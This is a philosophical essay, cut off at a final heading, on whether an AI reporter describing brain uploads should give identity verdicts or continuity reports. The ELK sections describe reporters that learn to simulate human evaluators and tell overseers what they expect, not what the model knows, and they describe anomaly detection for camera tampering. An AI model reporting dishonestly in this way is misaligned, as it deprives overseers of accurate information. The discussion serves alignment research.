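# Does Reporting Continuity Instead of Identity Remove Value Judgment from an AI Reporter?

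## What is an AI reporter asked when someone asks whether an upload is a particular person?

An AI reporter is a system, or part of one, that developers train to answer questions by reporting a model's information about the world. An upload is a computer emulation made from a scan of a person's brain. If uploads ever exist, relatives and courts will want to know whether a given upload is the person whose brain was scanned. They may well ask an AI reporter, since a capable model could have far more information about an upload's inner workings than any human examiner. The reporter could give an identity verdict, a yes or no answer to whether the later being is the same individual as the earlier person. It could also withhold the verdict and give a continuity report, describing which psychological and physical relations hold between the two, and to what degree. The continuity report may spare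 the reporter a judgment about what matters in survival, or it may only move that judgment into the choice, measurement and weighting of the relations.

In an invented case, Maria had 1,000 memories and 20 character traits, and four beings now go by her name. A is an upload with 950 of her memories and 12 of her traits. B is her living body after a brain injury, with 200 memories and 10 traits. C is a copy from an older scan, with 800 memories and 11 traits. D is an upload from a partial scan, with 400 memories and 18 traits. Only B has her brain. Nobody can count a person's memories, and memories may not come in countable units, but fixed numbers let us compare different ways of reporting the same facts.

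Laboratories are a long way from being able to upload a person. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define a whole brain emulation as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. They found that no method had yet recorded a whole brain, in any organism, at the resolution of single neurons and single spikes. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly, and in September 2026 videos of a "virtual fly" playing a video game spread online. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how such demonstrations worked and concluded that nobody has uploaded even a fly.

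*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports a survey that asked people who work on preserving bodies or brains for hoped-for later revival whether whole brain emulation would be genuine revival. The answer options ranged from a more or less full yes, with continuity of experience, to a more or less full no. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone who had been enthusiastic about surviving this way would keep expressing that enthusiasm simply because it was faithful. That is a good reason not to settle the question by asking A. If A insists that it is Maria, an examiner learns little more than that the emulation talks as Maria would have talked.

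### A person, someone like Maria, or Maria

Someone who points at A and asks "Is this Maria?" may want to know whether A is a person at all, whether A is just like Maria, or whether A is Maria. The answers to these questions differ more often than one might expect.

Whether A is a person depends on what sort of thing A is now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry, the most common account makes personhood depend on certain mental properties. On John Locke's seventeenth-century definition, a person is an intelligent being that can reason, reflect, and think of itself as the same thing at different times and places. A might meet this definition and still be a new person, not Maria. If the injury were bad enough, B might not meet it, but some philosophers would still hold that B is Maria, because they take human beings to be organisms, and an organism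 can outlive its capacity for thought.

When people say someone is "not the same person" since an accident, they are usually talking about likeness. A husband who says this about his wife means that her character has changed, and he assumes that she still exists. On the stipulated figures, none of the four beings is exactly like Maria, but this doesn't rule out that one of them is Maria, since Maria at forty was not exactly like Maria at twenty. A perfect match would not prove identity either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an imaginary machine that reads off a person's complete physical and mental condition in one box and assembles a duplicate in another. Two beings wake up with the same apparent memories, and each thinks it is the original, but one of them is wrong.

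The troublesome sense of identity here is numerical identity, which concerns whether Maria and A are one thing or two. This is different from asking what counts as evidence that they are one. Fingerprints can rightly persuade a court that the accused is the burglar, but they aren't what makes him the burglar. A's 950 memories might likewise be good evidence that A is Maria, or they might be part of what makes A Maria. Theories of personal identity disagree about which.

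The answer matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) entry explains, it seems right to hold someone responsible for a past action only if that individual did it, and reasonable for me to have a special concern for some future person only if that person will be me. If Maria committed a crime before the scans, a court would have to decide which of the four, if any, should answer for it. Knowing that A is a person much like Maria would not settle that question.

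### Connectedness, continuity and the empty question

To describe the four beings without calling any of them Maria, a reporter needs names for their links to her. Most come from the philosopher Derek Parfit, writing in 1984. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a mind at one time and a mind at another, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having an earlier belief, desire or character trait. Connectedness comes in degrees, and the figures for memories and traits in the Maria case measure it crudely.

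As memory is ordinarily understood, people can remember only their own experiences, so saying that A has Maria's memories already implies that A is Maria. Joseph Butler made this objection to Locke in 1736. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on identity and ethics credits to Sydney Shoemaker and Parfit, is to define a wider notion called quasi-memory. A being has a quasi-memory of an experience if someone had that experience and it caused the being's apparent memory in the right sort of way. If the figure of 950 counts quasi-memories, it doesn't settle whether A had the experiences.

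Direct memory cannot be the whole of identity, though, as Thomas Reid showed. In his example, an officer of forty remembers stealing apples as a boy of ten. At eighty, as a retired general, he remembers what he did as an officer but has forgotten the apples. The boy is the officer and the officer is the general, so the boy must be the general, yet no direct memory connects them. Parfit's solution was psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. He defined connectedness as strong if the number of direct psychological links over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the life of nearly every actual person. He considered half a workable threshold, though he did not think anyone could say precisely how much connectedness is enough.

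Physical continuity means that enough of the same brain or body continues to exist. Of the four, only B has it.

How a link came about matters too. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast an emulation with a large language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but when asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up a plausible answer. A true emulation would access the memory trace itself or report that there was none. Philosophers who base identity on psychological continuity agree that it must have the right kind of cause, but disagree about which kinds qualify. The narrow version accepts only the normal cause, which for a memory includes the survival of the brain that holds it. A wider version accepts any reliable cause, which would include a good scan, and the widest accepts any cause at all.

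The answer depends on the theory of identity, even when the facts about the four beings stay the same. If identity consists in the survival of enough of the brain, B is Maria. If it consists in psychological continuity with the normal cause, A, C and D are not Maria, and B is Maria only if the injury left enough of that continuity intact. If any reliable cause will do, A looks like a strong candidate, but most defenders of this view add that nobody else may be continuous with the earlier person in the same way, because one thing cannot be identical with two. Under that rule, if A and C are both continuous with Maria in this way, neither of them is Maria.

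These positions are all forms of reductionism, the view that a person's identity over time just consists in more particular physical and psychological facts, which we can describe without assuming who anyone is. Opponents, some of whom believe in souls, hold that identity is a further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity. If they are right, even a complete and accurate account of brains, bodies and memories could leave out whether Maria survived.

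For the reductionist, some questions about identity may be empty, meaning that their rival answers describe the same facts and not different possibilities. Parfit's example was a club that stops meeting. Years later, a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the old club had no rule about whether this would count as the same club, there may be no answer, and someone who knows everything the members did is not missing any fact. A reductionist can treat "Is D Maria?" the same way, although most people find it far harder to believe that such a question is empty when it is about themselves. Parfit also argued that what matters in survival is not identity but Relation R, his name for psychological connectedness and/or continuity with the right kind of cause.

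### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

An AI reporter that has to describe A's memories also faces a difficulty unrelated to theories of persons. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains it with an imaginary vault. An AI system runs the vault's sensors and actuators to protect a diamond. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. People use the predicted footage to judge which outcomes are good. Some sequences of actions end with the diamond gone and a fake on the pedestal, or with a camera that shows a diamond whatever is in the room. The footage looks fine in these cases, but the predictor could hardly have got it right without somehow representing the tampering, so in a plain sense it knows something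 that the people watching do not. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including what its human overseers cannot check.

The obvious approach is to attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Developers train it on situations simple enough that humans are sure of the right answers, and hope it stays honest in situations humans don't understand. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training.

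A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and answers "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from watching the footage. The two agree wherever people judge correctly, so training data without human mistakes cannot distinguish them. Data with human mistakes favor the simulator, which scores higher because it reproduces them.

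The same thing can happen with Maria. Suppose examiners are talking to a language model that was trained on her diaries and talks confidently about her childhood. A second model has analysed the program and internally represents that it contains no memory traces. A direct translator for the second model would report zero memories, while a human simulator would report whatever number the conversation had led the examiners to believe, which could be 950. So a continuity report can be just as dishonest as a verdict, even when it gives numbers.

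Christiano and colleagues seek only "narrow" elicitation, in which a reporter answers questions that already mean something to the human and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. They set aside cases that depend on an unclear definition. If an AI builds a strawberry from scratch, the reporter need not decide whether the object is really a strawberry, but it must not present it as fruit from a strawberry plant. Similarly, the reporter must distinguish a person who has lived through an ordinary day from a doppelganger whom a kidnapper has put in that person's place.

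A narrow reporter should therefore be able to tell Maria's family whether A came from a scan, whether the brain in B's skull is the one Maria had, and whether C lacks a memory because the experience came after the scan or because someone deleted it. If someone who already knows all this asks "Is A Maria?", the question is probably outside the reporter's task, unless identity is a further fact. In that case the question would have a definite answer, though nobody has explained how a predictor would learn it.

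Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers may be enough because AI systems mainly have to keep people safe while those people grow wiser, and can leave the hard questions to their later selves. They argue that by the time it is unclear whether humans are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. This argument works better for an AI guarding a vault than for one reporting on uploads at a clinic. If Maria wanted the scan and it went as planned, the unclear case is what she paid for, and her family cannot put off the question of whether the upload is her.

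### What an honest answer requires

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the current formal statement of the problem. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show what influences what, with special nodes for an agent's decisions and for the reward it gets in training. A variable is latent for the developers if they cannot observe it, and then their feedback cannot depend on it directly. A question points to one variable and asks for its value. Let Y be that variable, pa(D) the information the agent has when it answers, and M the agent's own model of the world. The answer y is honest if, for every other possible value y′,

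Pr(Y = y | pa(D)) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | pa(D)), with both probabilities taken from M.

The agent gives the value y that it thinks is most likely for Y. The answer is truthful if Y really is y. An agent with a poor model of the world can be honest and still give a wrong answer.

On these definitions, correct feedback does not guarantee honesty. Friedl and colleagues consider an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. They prove that training may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, if the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that do as well as possible in training. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the agent can learn, every agent that does as well as possible in training is a simulator. The theorems cover only strategies that judge agents by their behaviour, so they do not rule out methods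 that look inside the model.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers share one set of variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. "How many of Maria's 1,000 memories does A have?" can satisfy both assumptions once somebody has defined what counts as one memory. "Is A Maria?" satisfies them only if the model has a variable for being Maria, and a model that tracks brain states, memories and their causes may not need one. Friedl and colleagues ask what honesty would mean when a variable maps to nothing in the agent's model, but they leave the question open. Developers could still train a reporter on identity verdicts, but the rewards would then depend on the raters' opinions about persons, and a reporter that scored well would have learned those opinions.

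### Two answers for Maria's sister

In the most favourable case, the reporter translates honestly and is attached to a model that represents every fact the stipulations fix. Maria's sister points to A and asks whether this is Maria.

The reporter can answer "This is Maria," which is the kind of answer she asked for. But to give it, the reporter or its developers must already have decided that A's memories make up for the missing brain, that a scan is an acceptable cause, and that the existence of B, C and D does not prevent A from being Maria.

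Or the reporter can give her a continuity report and leave it there:

| Being | Maria's memories (of 1,000) | Maria's traits (of 20) | Maria's brain | Maria's body | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 12 | No | No | Upload from a scan |
| B | 200 | 10 | Yes, injured | Yes | Survived a brain injury |
| C | 800 | 11 | No | No | Copy from an older scan |
| D | 400 | 18 | No | No | Upload from a partial scan |

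In this table, "Maria" refers only to the earlier person, and no row contains the claim that any of the four is her.

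## Why would reporting continuity seem to remove the value judgment?

Maria's sister asked a yes-or-no question, and the reporter answered with a table. There is a respectable argument, mostly from Parfit, that the table leaves out nothing except a value judgment, though she may feel that the reporter dodged her question.

1. Whether A is Maria just consists in lower-level facts about brains, bodies, memories, traits and their causes.
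2. Once someone knows those facts, the question "Is A Maria?" is empty.
3. An answer to an empty question can only express a choice between descriptions, and people make that choice according to what they care about.
4. A reporter can state the lower-level facts without making any choice of that kind.

So a reporter makes a judgment about what matters in survival if it answers "This is Maria," but not if it only states the facts.

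### Nations, trees and operations

Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, explained the first premise by comparing people with nations. A nation's survival just consists in demographic, territorial, cultural and political continuity. These are partly matters of degree, and when they hold only in part, there may be no answer to whether the same nation still exists. Few people find this puzzling. A historian who knows what became of the inhabitants, territory, culture and government has nothing left to find out. Parfit held that the same is true of people. He named Locke, Hume and David Lewis among those who agreed, and conceded that "the great majority of those who think about the question" did not.

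The comparison clarifies the premise but gives little reason to believe it. Parfit offers a reason in *The Unimportance of Identity*. He imagines a range of operations in which a surgeon replaces different proportions of a person's cells with exact duplicates. If the surgeon replaces none, the patient wakes up as usual. Suppose that if the surgeon replaces all of them, the person who wakes up is a mere replica. If identity must always be a yes or a no, then somewhere in between, replacing a few more cells determines whether the patient or someone else wakes up. Parfit finds this hard to believe. Nor could anyone locate the border, because whoever woke up would be exactly like the patient and inclined to believe he was the patient. Parfit concludes that, unless people are something like indivisible souls, there is no answer in some of these cases to whether the patient is the one who wakes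 up.

For readers who think that even a complete replica would be the patient, he describes a second range of cases, in which the new cells resemble the old ones less and less. In the last case, the surgeon destroys the patient's body and makes a replica of Greta Garbo. Maria's four successors fall at scattered points on a similar range. Someone who believes that identity is a further fact can accept an undiscoverable border between the patient and someone else, but anyone who doesn't will struggle to explain why it falls at one point and not another.

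Parfit illustrates the second premise with a copse. Someone who knows that several trees grow together on a hill, and then hears that there is a copse on the hill, has learned only what English speakers call such a group of trees. Similarly, Parfit thinks that people who know all about the bodies and the psychological connections should stop asking "Will that person be me?" and ask "Would it be correct to call that person me?" The second wording shows that they lack, at most, a fact about language. He allows that whether an unfamiliar animal has survived a strange event may depend on how its species naturally develops, but this exception doesn't extend to artificial interventions such as uploading.

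Consciousness is a more serious limit. Suppose a creature wriggles violently after an injury, and scientists know everything about its behaviour and neurophysiology. Parfit finds it incredible that "It is in great pain" and "It feels nothing" could be two descriptions of the same state of affairs. So "Is A conscious?" is a real question even if "Is A Maria?" is an empty one, and the table has no column for consciousness. A reporter that treated the two questions alike would withhold a fact that Maria's sister may care about more than anything in the table. Parfit also points out that people who ask whether they are about to die usually want to know what will happen to their bodies, and whether their brains will go on supporting consciousness, rather than the answer to a conceptual question.

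### When an answer is only a choice

The third premise comes from *What We Believe Ourselves To Be*, a chapter of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit describes a club that ceases to exist and a later club that might be called the same one. People who decide to call it the same club already know what happened and are only choosing how to describe it.

But people can have reasons for such a choice. Parfit imagines a legal rule that counts an audio system as the same system if its new components cost less than half its original price. He calls rules like this "mere decisions". A price rule would suit an insurer, while a musician might care more about whether the system sounds the same, and neither would be mistaken about the system. Someone who decides that A counts as Maria because A has 950 of her memories has presumably decided that memories are important.

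But the premise holds only where ordinary usage leaves the question of identity open. On Parfit's account, a question can be empty and still have an answer. If Maria goes to sleep and wakes up, the answer to "Is this Maria?" is yes, although that answer adds nothing to a full description of the night. A reporter that says yes is using the name as everyone uses it, not expressing a preference for memories over bodies.

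Usage does seem to leave the question of identity open for uploads, but some theories would settle it. In *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings*, Olson (2015) examines a criterion that Parfit adopted later. Under this criterion, a future person is Maria if that person alone is psychologically continuous with her, and is so because they have enough of her brain. A future person who is neither uniquely continuous with her nor has enough of her brain is not Maria. In all other cases there is no answer. If A were her only successor, there would be no answer, because A would be uniquely continuous with her but have none of her brain. If C is also continuous with her, A is definitely not Maria. Olson shows that this criterion contradicts itself in some transplant cases, so it would be a poor one to build into a reporter. Still, any criterion that settles A's case would take A outside the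 third premise.

Olson also thinks it is misleading to say that such questions have no answer. If A is neither definitely Maria nor definitely not Maria, then that is the only correct answer. A reporter could give that answer without choosing between yes and no, but doing so would rely on a theory of identity.

### What the question stands in for

*Reasons and Persons* discusses at length why people should care about an empty question, but the most useful example for an AI reporter is in *Disguised Queries* (2008), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A factory worker sorts blue, furry, egg-shaped objects called bleggs from smooth red cubes called rubes. The factory wants the metals inside them. About 98% of bleggs contain vanadium, but the other 2% contain palladium, as rubes do. Nearly all bleggs also glow in the dark, including the ones with palladium.

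Suppose the worker finds an object that looks like an ordinary blegg but contains palladium. Someone who wants to know which bin it goes in should treat it as a rube, while someone who wants to know whether it will glow should treat it as a blegg. Yudkowsky argues that "Is it a blegg?" stands in for a different practical question each time, and that nobody would have a reason to ask it without a practical question behind it.

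In a sequel, *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* (2008), Yudkowsky supposes that the worker has already checked the colour, shape, fur, metal and glow. The question no longer stands in for any unknown feature, yet people still feel that something is unanswered. He compares this to a neural network with a central "blegg" unit connected to one unit for each observable feature. The central unit can still vary when all the outer units are fixed, and Yudkowsky suggests that from the inside this feels like an open question about the object. If he is right, the sister's sense that the reporter has dodged her question is poor evidence that the table is missing a fact.

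She probably has several questions, perhaps including whether A remembers the summers they spent together and whether it will treat her children as Maria did. A single "yes" would be a poor answer to both. A has 95% of Maria's memories but only 60% of her traits, so a "yes" about A would mislead her about its traits. D has 40% of the memories and 90% of the traits, so a "yes" about D would mislead her about its memories. The continuity report gives her separate information for each question, which is a strong practical advantage.

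Sometimes, though, the question behind "Is this Maria?" is about what should be done. An executor, for example, wants to know who should get the house. In the factory, an object's metal determines its bin only because somebody has already decided to collect vanadium. Nobody has made the corresponding decision about the house, and adding columns to the table wouldn't settle it. This doesn't count against the proposal, because its defenders want the reporter to leave that decision to others.

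Maria's sister might answer that she doesn't care about memories and traits for their own sake, but wants to know whether this is her sister. Parfit's reply, which the philosopher Mark Johnston called an Argument from Below, is that if one fact just consists in certain others, only those others can matter. According to Parfit, anyone who thinks otherwise treats language as more important than reality. Johnston argued in the opposite direction, from above, that the lower-level facts may matter because of what they add up to, even if they are trivial in themselves.

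Parfit illustrates the dispute with a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart still beats. He would ask whether the heartbeat is worth anything in itself. Someone who argues from above could say that it is good to be alive and that the heartbeat is part of what being alive consists in. They disagree about what matters. Developers who drop the verdict because they think it doesn't matter have sided with Parfit, but others might drop it because they think the family should decide.

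### The chair, the ship and the strawberry

Christiano and colleagues reached a similar position while working out which questions an honest reporter has to answer. They imagine an AI that represents the world as constantly changing fundamental fields, while its human overseers think in terms of lasting solid objects. If someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, the AI should say yes, even if it doesn't represent the chair as a single lasting thing. This is because the person asking explains why the chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair at 7:05 by the fact that it is the same chair.

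If somebody swapped the chair for a look-alike at 7:05, it would be plainly wrong to answer that this is the same chair and nothing has happened to it. If somebody replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, it would be less clear whether to call it the same chair, but it would still be plainly wrong to say that nothing had happened.

Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace its parts over many years. They want the reporter to distinguish between the possible reasons the ship looks the same, and don't much care whether it is the same ship. Here, it looks the same because people who repair a ship tend to choose similar parts.

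Their AI-built strawberry shows how far back the explanation may have to go. If the strawberry came from a plant that the AI had also built, it may be unclear whether that plant counts as a strawberry plant. But one can keep asking where each plant and seed came from, and for an ordinary strawberry the answers lead back to a plant that was clearly a strawberry plant and was growing before the AI did anything strange.

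A's memories have a history of this kind. Suppose A describes a summer at a lake just as Maria would. It does so because the summer left a memory trace in Maria's brain, and a scanner copied that trace into the program. Traced back, the chain leads to Maria before the scan, and nobody doubts who she was. If technicians had fed her diary to a language model, the chain would run through the diary, and the reporter would have to make that clear. It would also be wrong to tell her sister "This is Maria" and let her think Maria had gone on living in the usual way.

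This supports the continuity report, though less than it may seem. Christiano and colleagues would be satisfied once the reporter had explained the scan, but they give no reason why it shouldn't also add a verdict. In the ordinary case of the chair, they think it should say "yes".

The Alignment Research Center's interest in causes has outlasted most of its 2021 proposals. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a plan to find the normal reason a model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera, and then to test whether the same reason applies in each new case. If a robber replaced the diamond with an atom-for-atom replica, the normal explanation would still fail. A diamond usually keeps its structure because that structure is stable under small disturbances, but here somebody engineered an enormous disturbance to leave the arrangement unchanged.

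An upload with all 1,000 of Maria's memories and all 20 of her traits would fail the test for the same reason. The Alignment Research Center says it does not ultimately care about the semantics, so a failed test need not mean "not Maria". But it suggests defining "not stealing the diamond" as any action that leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason. Applied to people, that definition would favour the narrow version of psychological continuity, which accepts only the normal cause. The facts about the scan would be the same whichever version was used, and the preference for the normal cause would come from the definition.

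### Hiding something that matters

Christiano and colleagues say that to show a method for training reporters doesn't work, one has to argue that the model hid "something that matters". Some condition like this is unavoidable, because every answer leaves out almost everything. But it means that nobody can tell whether a reporter has failed without some view of what is important. Christiano and colleagues take such a view when they describe their "core interest" as the causal history behind people looking safe.

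Their examples draw the line partly by which explanations people already have. Alice asks Bob for a random number, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. The reporter is allowed to attribute this to randomness, since people expect no better explanation of a random choice. If Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine in a hollowed-out part of Bob's brain produces "Paris", the reporter is not allowed to say that Bob learned it in school, because people already have that explanation and here it is false. Checking whether people's explanations are true doesn't require ranking what matters. This check works well for a family that wrongly believes A came from a scan, but less well for a family that knows about the scan and wants to know what else has changed.

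A discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a case in which people have no explanation to check. A surgical robot turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. Every organ is healthy, but the dog's reversed biochemistry cannot use any food on Earth, and it starves. Moving or rotating the dog would have been harmless, and nobody minds if a diamond in a vault becomes its own mirror image. The argument was that a system must know what people value about the dog to know which of these changes to flag. One reply was that a reporter can answer "ambiguous" in strange cases, and a planner can steer towards outcomes where the answer is clear. That might save the dog, but it helps Maria's family less, because the strange outcome has already happened and they want to hear about it. The table doesn't mention whether A stores her memories in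 a different file format, which they are unlikely to care about, or whether A can form new memories, which they will care about a great deal.

Reporting continuity also requires sorting causes into normal and abnormal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center imagines a robber whose swarm of nanobots seizes the diamond. The AI's own swarm shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place. Did it stay in the vault for the usual reason? The researcher doubts that anyone can draw the boundary so that tampering with the cameras counts as abnormal and this rescue does not. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its method might flag a clever new defence as readily as tampering. A scan that went exactly as Maria hoped would also be harmless but unusual.

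Christiano and colleagues reply that we should deal with the unambiguous failures first. They think an informal sense of what matters is good enough until somebody finds a training method with no such failures, and every method they considered had one. People don't need a theory of value to agree that it matters whether the diamond is gone, and a reporter that passed off a diary-trained chatbot as a scan of Maria would have failed by anyone's standards. Their reply is persuasive as advice on what to work on first, but it relies on judgments of importance that everyone happens to share. Maria's relatives may share far fewer of them once they have ruled out fraud.

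The objections to the argument target different premises. People who believe that identity is a further fact reject premise 1 and have no reason to accept premise 2. Ordinary usage and Olson's point about indeterminate answers narrow premise 3, since a verdict can sometimes report a correct answer. The mirror-image dog and the nanobots count against premise 4, because someone must decide which changes and causes are worth mentioning. Parfit (1999) similarly conceded in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes* that whether a description is complete depends partly on the describer's aim. Richard Jeffrey's proposal that scientists report probabilities and leave the decisions to others depends on a premise much like the fourth. A reductionist who accepts the first three premises can still reject premise 4.

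## Does leaving out the verdict take a side on what persons are?

A reporter can be neutral between views of what is worth caring about without being neutral between theories of what a person is, and vice versa. If it tells Maria's sister that there is no fact about whether A is Maria, it sides with Parfit on a question that divides philosophers, but leaves open who should get the house. If it tells her that A isn't Maria because persons are living organisms, it sides with a different theory, but still leaves open who should get the house and how anyone should treat A.

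That second reply is an identity verdict, yet it contains no obvious value judgment. If there is a fact about who A is, a verdict is true or false, much as a statement about the diamond is. The case for dropping verdicts because they express values therefore depends on a theory of persons that conflicts with several well-known ones.

### Souls, particles and definite answers

Richard Swinburne, a philosopher in the tradition of Descartes, holds that each of us is a soul, a purely mental substance whose only essential property is the capacity for consciousness. As Nagel explains in a review of *Are We Bodies or Souls?*, Swinburne treats physical and mental continuity as evidence of identity, not as what identity consists of. The more of Maria's brain a later person has, and the more of her life that person seems to remember, the more likely that person is to be Maria. But in *Our Soul Makes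 Us Who We Are*, Swinburne (2021) says that a later person is either totally the same as an earlier one or not at all the same.

If Swinburne is right, at most one of the four beings is Maria, and the continuity report gives her sister evidence about which one, if any, but not the answer. The evidence also conflicts, since B has the brain and A has most of the memories, and Swinburne's rule gives no way to weigh one against the other.

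Swinburne's main argument uses a story about a mad surgeon, in an extract that accompanies The Philosophers' Magazine's *Summary of Are We Bodies or Souls?* The surgeon will put one half of Alexandra's cerebrum into each of two other captives, Alex and Sandra, and then kill one of them. Alexandra wants to survive, and she may choose beforehand which of them dies. Some philosophers would say that our concept of "same person" doesn't cover such cases, so it is neither true nor false that she will be either of them. Her choice would then make no difference to whether she survives. Swinburne finds this incredible, because people facing brain surgery hope to survive it and don't seem irrational to do so.

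He also attacks the idea that identity comes in degrees. Suppose Alex will win a million dollars and Sandra will be tortured. If Alexandra were partly identical to each, she should expect something partly pleasant and partly unpleasant, but nobody in the story has such an experience. A continuity report doesn't claim that identity comes in degrees, but a reader who sees that A has 950 of 1,000 memories could easily conclude that A is 95% Maria. The report would have to make plain that the figure measures memories.

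One can believe that questions about personal identity have definite answers without believing in souls. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm considered a person who divides into two people, Lefty and Righty. As Parfit reports in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Chisholm insisted that "Will I be Lefty?" has a definite yes or no answer "even if all our normal criteria for personal identity should break down". Chisholm also suggested that a person might be a microscopic particle in the brain that never gains or loses a part. Donahue, in *The Person as a Brain Microparticle*, thinks Chisholm's own argument for this fails, but offers a better argument for definite answers. In his argument, someone who dreads a future pain presupposes that they are the subject who will feel it. A present conscious state is either wholly mine or wholly not mine, so whether a future state will be mine must also have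 a yes or no answer, and no convention about words could settle it.

On the particle hypothesis, A, C and D are not Maria, because a scanner copies information and leaves the particle where it is. B is Maria only if the particle survived the injury. The table has no column for the particle, and a model that tracked every particle in B's skull might still not represent one of them as Maria.

Few readers will find the particle plausible, but the conviction behind it is widespread. Nagel agrees that anyone can feel its force, but he asks whether it might be an illusion we are stuck with, because we cannot imagine from the inside that it could be indeterminate whether we will exist. We do accept borderline cases for restaurants and bicycles. In Parfit's range of operations, replacing a few more cells would have to decide who wakes up. Swinburne replies that tiny changes at a synapse can decide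 whether a neuron fires, so a tiny change might also decide this. The comparison helps less than he thinks, because instruments can detect a neuron firing, while the people on either side of Parfit's border would be indistinguishable. There could still be an undetectable fact about who wakes up, and it may not even depend on a soul or a particle. *No Work for a Theory of Personal Identity*, a commentary on Swinburne's book, proposes that philosophers cannot analyse a person's continued existence any further.

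### The organism that stays behind

Animalism, the view that human people are biological organisms, gives definite answers about A and B without any of this. Olson (2008) gives the main argument for it in *Précis of The Human Animal*. Whenever Maria sat in a chair, a human animal with her brain, senses and education sat there too, and it presumably thought whatever she thought. If she was not that animal, there were two thinkers in the chair, and it is hard to see how either could have known which one it was. Olson avoids this problem by holding that she was the animal.

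An animal continues to exist as long as its biological life does, that is, while it keeps taking in matter, expelling waste, fighting infection and generally maintaining its structure. Psychological continuity isn't necessary for this, since every human animal starts as an embryo with no psychology and may end in a vegetative state. It isn't sufficient either, because a surgeon who moves a cerebrum into another head has moved an organ from one animal to another, as in a liver transplant.

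So B is Maria, and would be even with no memories at all, but A is not. Olson points out in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* that a brain scan may leave the organism unharmed or destroy it, but it never converts the organism into information and moves it to a computer. On this view, nobody can send Maria by telegraph any more than they could send a dog. The same goes for C and D.

Unlike Swinburne, an animalist can find the answer in the continuity report, in the column for Maria's body. But the rest of the table could mislead readers. Someone who compares A's 950 memories with B's 200 would naturally think A is the stronger candidate, even though memories are irrelevant on Olson's theory.

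Other theories combine the two kinds of continuity. *The Hybrid Account of Personal Persistence* argues that either psychological or biological continuity is enough for a person to persist. If a scan preserves psychological continuity, A and B each qualify as Maria through a different kind of continuity, even though they are two beings and she seems to have been one.

### One person, two successors

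Philosophers call this kind of case fission. In Parfit's version, surgeons divide a patient's brain and put each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have the patient's character and seem to remember the patient's life.

Parfit sees three possible outcomes for the patient and finds each hard to believe. The first is that the patient doesn't survive. But people have survived losing half their brain, so a patient could presumably survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other, and it would be odd if a second successful transplant turned this into a death. The second is that the patient survives as one of the two people, but the halves are exactly alike, so nothing seems to make the patient one rather than the other. The third is that the two bodies together are one person with a divided mind, but they can live apart, develop differently and never meet.

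People who believe in definite answers usually defend the second outcome. Donahue notes that on Chisholm's hypothesis, the patient goes wherever the particle goes. Merricks questions Parfit's demand for an explanation. If "Lefty" just names a certain individual, asking what makes the patient Lefty is like asking what makes the patient the patient.

Parfit (1993) drew a conclusion about what matters:

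1. The patient cannot be the same person as both Lefty and Righty.
2. Each of them, taken alone, is related to the patient in a way that includes everything that matters in survival.
3. So what matters in survival is not identity.

The second premise doesn't assume that Relation R is what matters. Each successor has half of the brain, so even someone who thinks that survival requires the brain can accept the premise. Parfit argues that if only one transplant had worked, the person who woke up would have been the patient. On his view, only Righty's existence prevents the patient from being Lefty, and it would be mysterious if that made Lefty's existence as bad as death for the patient. He allows that having two successors may not be quite as good as ordinary survival. But he says that even if being married twice is not as good as being married once, it is absurd to claim that it amounts to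 remaining single.

Maria's case is less favourable to Parfit, because B kept her whole brain and A got only information from it. Olson imagines kidnappers who scan his brain without harming it, create a computer person from the scan, and let him choose whether they torture the computer person or the human being with his body. If uploading preserved what matters, he should be indifferent. He would far rather they tortured the computer person and doubts that this is unusual, though he admits he could be wrong about his own interests. Someone who shares his reaction can accept everything Parfit says about the divided brain and still deny that A has what mattered in Maria's survival.

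Even at its strongest, the fission argument is about how much identity matters, not whether it exists. Parfit can consistently say that the patient is definitely neither Lefty nor Righty, and that this is no great loss. A reporter that cites fission to show there is no fact about A draws the wrong conclusion from it.

### Two Marias all along

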